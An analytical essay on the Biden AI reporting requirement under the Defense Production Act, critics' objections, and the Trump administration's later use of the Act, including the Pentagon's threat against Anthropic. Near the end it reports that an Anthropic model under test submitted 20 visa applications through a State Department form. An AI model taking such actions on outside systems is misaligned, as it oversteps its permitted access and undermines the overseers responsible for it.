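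A hacker who copied every report could therefore not have run any of the models. But the reports would still have contained trade secrets useful to competitors, such as when a company planned to start its next large training run and how much computing power it had.

The red-team results might have been the most dangerous part of the reports, although Villasenor did not discuss them. Companies had to report any tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. A detailed answer might have described unfixed flaws or a way around the model's safeguards.

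BIS's proposed rule would have allowed questions beyond the listed topics, which left some doubt about what else companies might have to provide. It did not expressly exclude requests for code or model weights. Such a request would have gone well beyond Biden's order, and BIS could have reassured companies by ruling it out.

### Confidentiality and security

BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential under Section 705(d), which bans disclosure without a presidential decision and sets criminal penalties for officials who break the ban.

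These protections were strongest against an official who might leak a company's plans to a competitor or a journalist, and weaker against hackers. The penalty applies only to willful violations, so an official who carelessly left a file unprotected would not have committed this crime.

Section 705(d) also does not specify whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosing it. BIS often conducts surveys for other agencies, and each extra copy would have given hackers another chance to steal the information. The section does not require the president to warn a company before releasing its information.

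Section 707 of the DPA protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with a rule or order under the act. A cloud company could probably have used this defense if a customer sued it for revealing details that their contract required it to keep secret.

The proposed rule included much less on practical security. Companies would have emailed their notices to BIS, then answered its questions in a "form and manner" that BIS would prescribe later. BIS asked the public for advice on storing the reports but did not propose encryption, limits on which employees could read them, or a date for deleting them.

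Asking for advice before choosing a system was reasonable. But until the system was chosen, companies could not judge how safe their information would be, and the trade associations that objected to email had a good point.

As her main example of poor security, Mace said the Commerce Department "could not protect Secretary Raimondo's own email account from being hacked" in 2023. The Washington Times described the hack as devastating and said it had compromised the emails of department personnel. Less than six months after Mace raised the hack, BIS proposed collecting its notices by email. The notices would have contained less information than the detailed answers, but anyone reading the inbox could have learned which companies were planning large training runs or clusters.

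The hack is weaker evidence about how BIS would have protected the detailed answers, which it might have stored in a separate system. BIS had been collecting confidential business information through its surveys for decades. Villasenor's examples came from other government bodies and Mace's from the department's email, not from the survey program. But even a perfect record with those surveys would not have proved that BIS could protect the AI companies' answers, because foreign spies have more reason to steal an AI company's security plans than a footwear manufacturer's employment figures.

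Mace asked the four witnesses whether they could trust the department to keep the data from China or another adversary. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson said no, and Chilson added that "we should not have to". Jennifer Huddleston said that cybersecurity needed more discussion inside and outside government. Nicol Turner Lee, who worked at the same think tank as Villasenor, said yes.

The companies with the most to lose were less alarmed than Mace. Anthropic asked BIS to handle the data securely but did not object to reporting in principle, which suggests it considered the risk manageable.

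### The fear of pressure on speech

Opponents objected that officials might use the reports to restrict speech. In their February 2024 letter, the Republican attorneys general warned that the government could use its control over AI for political ends. They gave the example, quoted by Fox News, of "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'". The Utah Attorney General also said that regulation should not introduce political bias by stifling whatever the administration considered disinformation.

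At Mace's hearing, Thierer warned that this might happen without formal censorship, through "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure a company instead of giving it a legal order. He said authorities had used such information in the past to intimidate people "without due process", but gave no example in that exchange.

If a company's test results showed that its model answered election questions in ways officials disliked, an official could call the company and suggest a change. BIS also runs U.S. export controls, so a company that needed its approval to sell abroad might agree even though BIS had no power to demand the change. The First Amendment forbids officials to coerce companies into suppressing lawful speech but allows them to try persuasion, and it can be hard to prove which one an official used.

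Chilson was more concerned about a "chilling effect" on people who used AI tools to say things they thought the government would not like. This concern was less convincing, because Section 4.2 covered developers' activities and test results, not users' conversations. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told agencies to combat the chilling of First Amendment rights that can result from improper collection of people's data.

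Mace cited the dispute over Hunter Biden's laptop, saying former intelligence officials had wrongly called it Russian disinformation. Her example supports the view that officials can mistakenly call information false, but it did not involve a company's confidential test results.

### Disinformation and discrimination in the order

Most of the language that worried critics was outside the reporting requirement:

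- Section 1, the statement of purpose, named disinformation, discrimination and bias among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. It did not require companies to do anything about them.
- Section 7 mostly told agencies how to address discrimination in areas such as criminal justice, public benefits and housing.
- Section 10.1 called for advice to agencies on preventing "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". This was part of the guidance on the government's own use of AI.
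- Section 3 defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs".

Only the definition of red-teaming in Section 3 was directly connected to the reports, because companies had to submit red-team results. BIS copied that definition into its proposed rule. This made little difference at first, because until NIST finished its testing guidance, companies had to report only on the order's four interim subjects, which did not include discrimination.

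The subject most likely to involve speech was the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events". BIS did not define the phrase, so an official could have read it to include tests of whether a model could produce political propaganda. But BIS said it wanted these results because of the threat from foreign adversaries and terrorists.

The list could also have grown, because Biden had asked NIST for guidance on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of large models, and companies would later have had to report the results of relevant tests based on that guidance. If NIST had recommended testing for biased or misleading answers, those results might have gone to BIS too. The attorneys general were therefore right to raise the issue with NIST, although Section 4.2 did not require developers to prove that their models could combat disinformation.

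BIS's open-ended questions created the same problem. The bureau could have avoided much of it by stating in the rule that it would not ask how models answered questions about politics or religion.

### Turner Lee's answer

Turner Lee told Mace that the critics were "conflating surveillance technology" with accountability, which she said was what the order required. She meant that developers should answer for their training data and testing when people use AI for high-stakes purposes.

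Her distinction was a fair answer to the suggestion that the government would be watching what people said, but it did not answer Thierer's objection, because an official could misuse a report collected for a good reason. She also described the requirement too broadly, since Section 4.2 did not list training data among the things companies had to report.

Some of Turner Lee's other answers made the critics' fears seem more reasonable. Mace asked whether the government should be the "ultimate arbiter" of disinformation and social harm in AI systems, and Turner Lee said yes, with civil society and industry alongside it. She also said yes when Mace asked whether companies should have to hand over test results about politics or religion, "especially in high stakes". Turner Lee did not speak for the administration, and both answers went further than the order. She could have pointed out that the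 four subjects of the first reports did not include religion or political opinions, and that BIS had no power to make a company change its model.

Officials can also pressure an AI company without seeing its test results. The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026 because it wanted the company to remove limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Cato Institute.

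The fear of leaks or political pressure could have caused harm even if neither happened. Under the interim wording, a company had to report only the tests it had conducted, so one that did not trust the government could have tested less or recorded its results more vaguely. Its own engineers would then have known less about the model's risks.

### Evidence of leaks or misuse

The requirement was in force for just under a year, and the attorneys general and Mace voiced their fears within its first two months. The breaches and the laptop dispute that critics cited did not involve the companies' answers, so they were evidence of what might go wrong rather than of how BIS had handled those answers.

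Outsiders would have struggled to detect misuse because BIS kept the answers confidential. A company that had given in to informal pressure would have had little reason to admit it, and a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the files would have tried to hide it. The lack of a public complaint would therefore be weak evidence that the information was safe or that officials had used it properly.

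The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, one of the critics, asked Congress in March 2024 to require each agency's inspector general to review the agency's use of the DPA every year. An inspector general with access to the reports could have checked who had read them and whether officials had contacted companies about their models' political answers, then published the findings without revealing trade secrets.

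## Did the critics keep to their objections after Republicans took power?

President Trump kept the platform's promise and ended the AI reporting requirement on his first day back in office. But his administration did not adopt the critics' narrow view of the DPA. In February 2026, his defense secretary threatened to use the act against an AI company far more forcefully than Biden had. In October, the White House told AI companies they had to report security incidents.

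Republicans in Congress moved partway toward the critics' position. A House committee approved a bill that would tighten Section 705 but would not exempt AI or require an emergency.

These events show more about whether the administration and the committee were consistent than about whether individual critics were. Ted Cruz, Mike Rounds, Nancy Mace and Jay Obernolte did not make the threat, and neither did Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson, Americans for Prosperity, NetChoice or Andreessen Horowitz. The threat is not evidence that any of them approved of it. But their arguments from 2023 and 2024 can be applied to what the administration did.

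### The revocation

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to the White House. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported that agencies had by then largely finished the studies Biden had asked for, but that one major piece of the order, the reporting requirement, had remained in force until that day.

The administration said Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology. On 23 January Trump signed a second order, in which he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

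Both reasons matched the party's platform, and neither concerned the limits of the president's power. The revocation therefore ended the requirement without settling whether Section 705 had allowed it. A formal opinion that the section did not cover such reports would have made it more awkward for a later president to require them again.

The second order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The officials leading that work included David Sacks, a venture investor who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in 2024 and was now his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency.

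### The end of the proposed rule

BIS had only proposed its rule on quarterly reports when Trump revoked the order. Proposed rules aren't binding, so companies never had to file the reports.

The revocation left BIS without a presidential instruction to carry out, though it did not itself withdraw the proposal. In his order of 23 January, Trump also told officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's order and to suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies by then, according to Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation.

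The administration dropped the AI reports, but BIS kept the power to demand information that Biden had used to collect them, and went on using it for industrial base surveys. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule also continued to protect the answers companies had already given.

### Three extensions without reform

The DPA's expiry in September 2025 gave Republicans an opportunity to limit the act's use for AI, as Cruz's office and John Thune had discussed wanting to do in January 2024. Republicans now controlled both houses of Congress, Thune was Senate majority leader, and there was no longer a Democratic president to veto their changes.

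Republicans did not narrow Section 705 in the two short extensions passed after the Act lapsed in autumn 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" was still in the section in April 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee voted to shorten it.

The third extension, a single sentence in September's stopgap spending act, kept the Defense Production Act in force until 11 December 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the text when the House took up the bill on 1 September. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, and the House then passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire.

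Those votes are poor evidence of what members thought about the DPA, because the same bill funded most of the government. But they show a weakness in the plan to use renewal as leverage, since Congress could avoid a debate about the act by changing its expiry date in a bill that had to pass anyway.

Rosenberg (2026) reports in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November. Without an extension, most of the act would expire on 11 December, though the Section 705 power would remain in force.

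### The bill to rewrite Section 705

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced a much more substantial bill on 25 February 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The committee's version, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and change the president's power to demand information in two ways.

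The bill would let the president require only information that is "necessary" to enforce or administer the act. Officials may currently obtain information "in order to" carry out a study of the defense industry. The bill would require the information to be "essential" to the study.

If a future president wanted AI reports again, BIS could still argue under the new wording that it could not study the industry without knowing who owned large computing clusters or planned large training runs. It would have more trouble requiring the results of tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, because it would have to explain why a study of industrial capacity could not be done without them. Under the old wording, it needed to show only a looser connection.

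Open-ended questions would be even harder to defend, because officials cannot show that an answer is essential before they write the question. The bill would therefore strengthen some of the critics' better legal arguments. But it would not end mandatory reports, and its changes to Section 705 contain no exception for AI.

The bill would also add public health emergency preparedness and response to the definition of national defense, which could make the biological tests easier to justify. BIS could then argue that it needed the test results to study whether American drug companies could respond to an engineered outbreak. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had asked Congress in 2024 to limit the act's definitions to defense, but this change would broaden them.

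The committee did not accept the argument that the president should need an emergency before demanding reports. The Congressional Research Service describes a new condition that would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That condition may be less strict than this description suggests. The bill places it in the subsection on controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, so an ordinary priority order for the military might not require an emergency.

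The bill would respond to a few of the other complaints from 2024:

- The maximum fine for an official who willfully discloses a company's confidential answers would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The president could not use Section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. The AI requirement had not asked for any, so this would not have changed it much.
- Agencies would have to send the interagency committee that oversees the act a yearly list of what they had done under Titles I and III. The list would not have to include demands for information under Section 705, so it might not reveal a new AI survey.

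Anyone suing over an action under the act would have to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so opponents of a future AI rule could not look for a sympathetic trial judge elsewhere. That court had accepted a loose link between notices about union rights and the cost of government contracts, although it might read the DPA more strictly.

The bill would strengthen Congress's role in one way and weaken it in another. It would stop presidents from waiving the duty to notify Congress about large DPA loans and purchases, as the foundation had wanted. But purchases above $50 million would no longer need an act of Congress. Notice to two committees would be enough, and the threshold for notice would double to $100 million. Republicans who had said in 2024 that Congress should decide were now supporting a bill that would let officials make some large decisions without a vote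 in Congress.

The bill mentions AI as a technology for the government to study. A new subcommittee of officials would examine how emerging technologies could help national defense, and it would have to consider AI. This fits Gina Raimondo's description of AI as a modern defense technology better than Obernolte's claim that AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain.

No senator had introduced a companion bill by 13 August. Supporters may have tried another way to pass the changes, because an amendment drafted in June for the annual defense bill and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) begins with the same text. The stopgap that Congress passed in September still used the act's old section numbers, which the proposed changes would replace, so those changes had not become law by then.

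### Energy projects under the DPA

While Congress was considering limits, Trump was using the act's funding powers widely. Republicans had set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases in their July 2025 budget law. The law did not specify what the money was for, but the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind, according to Roll Call.

The Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to support coal plants, a coal export terminal and power lines. On 19 October 2026 it announced funding for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. While campaigning in Texas for a Republican Senate candidate, Vice President J. D. Vance announced plans to use the act to expand an oil refinery in the state.

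This spending is consistent with some of the 2024 arguments. Thierer had said that the act was about production, and a refinery expansion increases production. Congress had also put energy production in the definition of national defense and provided the money. A critic could support the pipeline and oppose the AI reports without contradiction by arguing that the government should use the act to fund industry, not to regulate it.

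Trump's Title III spending on coal and gas is harder to reconcile with the broader complaint that presidents had used a defense law for any policy they liked. Some members of Congress had opposed Biden's use of Title III for clean energy, and officials justified Trump's projects partly as a way to reduce energy prices.

In April 2026 Trump issued a series of findings that energy supplies were essential to national defense. In each one he waived some of the Defense Production Act's normal requirements, including the requirement that Congress pass a law to authorize actions above $50 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that Biden had used the same waiver in February 2023.

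The Defense Department's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion under the act. Congress had provided at least $13.1 billion in total since 2020, so the department was asking for more than twice as much in one year. Much of the request was for missiles, munitions, chemicals and minerals, which are closer to the act's original purpose than pipelines. But an administration that wanted to reserve the act for occasional emergencies would not have asked for so much.

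### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The clearest test came on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a meeting that he might use the DPA to force the company to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its AI model, Claude. He gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree before he might do so.

The Pentagon had signed a contract that barred it from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions.

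Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat the next day, before the deadline and when there was no formal order to examine. He thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which contains several powers that differ greatly in strength.

The mildest power under the Defense Production Act lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'. For an AI company, this would mean giving the Pentagon faster access to the same product everyone else buys. Officials use this power regularly, including for software, and it was not in dispute.

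The stronger powers let the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose research Rozenshtein cites. Courts have therefore had little chance to rule on its limits.

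Rozenshtein considered two demands Hegseth might make. The first was for the existing model without the restrictions in the contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, since the model would not change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold and that it did not offer anyone an unrestricted version.

Each side can cite the Commerce Department's regulations. A company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who had defended the AI reports in 2024, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

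A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. The government could answer that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

Rozenshtein compared this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. But a court might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicted its own product.

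Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), NetChoice's challenge to a Florida social media law, the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. Anthropic could try to extend that reasoning to its choices in training a model, though several justices were skeptical about how far the protection reaches.

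### Why this went further than Biden's reports

Section 4.2 had left companies free to sell their models to anyone, on any terms, but Hegseth wanted to set the terms himself. Rozenshtein called Title I compulsion "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting requirement, and noted the irony that Republicans had called that requirement overreach.

He thought Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The precedent made it harder to argue that the DPA did not cover AI at all, but it did not show that the president could dictate how a company sold its product.

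The precedent was also weak because no court had ruled on the AI reports. The government could cite only what an earlier administration had done, and many members of the government's own party had called that action unlawful.

Hegseth weakened his position further by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government would have to argue that the company was too risky to rely on and also so important that the military had to have its product.

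A threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Rozenshtein quoted Baker's observation that a possible power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result without being used. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, which left Anthropic isolated.

### Applying the 2024 arguments to the threat

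In February 2024, the Republican attorneys general warned that the Biden administration would use the reporting requirement to press developers to shape their models to its liking. Two years later, Hegseth openly put this kind of pressure on a company. The warning describes his threat better than it describes anything BIS is known to have done with the reports. Thierer's concern about informal pressure by officials also applies to Hegseth's threat.

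Rounds and Mace had objected that no war or national emergency justified using the act for AI. Anyone who accepted that argument in 2024 would also have to accept that Hegseth needed to identify an emergency. The argument was as weak in law against Hegseth as it had been against Biden.

Chilson's main objection was that Congress should make the rules for AI. That objection applies at least as strongly to the dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein argued that the dispute arose because Congress had not set rules on the military's use of AI for autonomous weapons or surveillance. He thought neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should decide.

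Other objections would not apply to a DPA order to Anthropic. Obernolte said in 2024 that the companies that would have to report had nothing to do with defense supplies. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract by 2026, so he could accept such an order without abandoning that objection. Thierer's view that the act is for production is probably consistent with a priority order for Claude. It offers less support for an order to remove safeguards, because removing them would not increase production.

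Among the critics' organizations, the Cato Institute most clearly kept to its objections. Jennifer Huddleston had warned on its behalf about how later presidents might use Biden's precedent, and its 2026 essay criticized both parties' use of the act. Ashley Mehra had also applied her narrow reading to both Trump and Biden.

Davidson introduced his bill the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, but it was probably not a response, because a long bill with Democratic cosponsors takes more than a day to prepare. The committee had another seven weeks to react before it reported the bill in April. Its version would narrow Title I in places, for example by deleting "or appropriate" from the president's power to require priority orders, but it did not specify whether the president could make a company drop its conditions of use.

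### Reporting returns in another form

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. By October his administration had a framework for overseeing AI models but had not made it public. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it.

Several of Biden's critics, including the National Taxpayers Union and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had feared that the reporting requirement was licensing or a step toward it. If Conner's description is right, the administration that repealed the requirement had come closer to licensing than Biden did.

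The attorneys general had also complained that Biden's process was opaque, but his order and BIS's proposed rule were both public. Companies could check the thresholds for themselves, and BIS had asked for comments. Smaller developers in particular have less chance to find out whether an unpublished framework applies to them, or to object to it.

Mandatory reporting came back in October 2026. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised. The next day Anthropic published a report on several such incidents and said the activity had stopped.

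The White House task force on AI then said that companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relays an Axios report. The task force did not say how it would enforce the obligation or what penalties companies would face.

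Aydogan's account does not identify a law behind the demand, and a White House statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies. Biden had cited the DPA, and BIS had named Section 705 and explained its reasoning, but Chilson and Mace had said this was not enough. By their standard, an obligation with no stated legal basis should be more objectionable.

Section 705 would be an awkward basis for the new reports. BIS could fairly easily connect a company's computing power to the defense industry's capacity, but would find it much harder to make that connection for a model's fake visa applications. The government might instead rely on another law, or on voluntary cooperation from companies whose products it buys and whose exports it controls.

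A critic could reasonably support incident reports and still oppose Biden's requirement for regular reports on every large model. A company reports an incident after something has gone wrong, and the government may need to know quickly if a model has entered its systems. Incident reports also would not necessarily reveal planned training runs or how a company protects its model weights.

The October demand was broader in other ways, however. The task force told companies to fix the problem as well as report it, and the obligation reportedly applies to all AI companies, not just the few largest developers. The argument about startups was weak against a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is stronger against a rule with no reported size limit. A small developer not covered by Biden's order could now have to investigate an incident, report it to the White House and show that it had fixed the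 cause.
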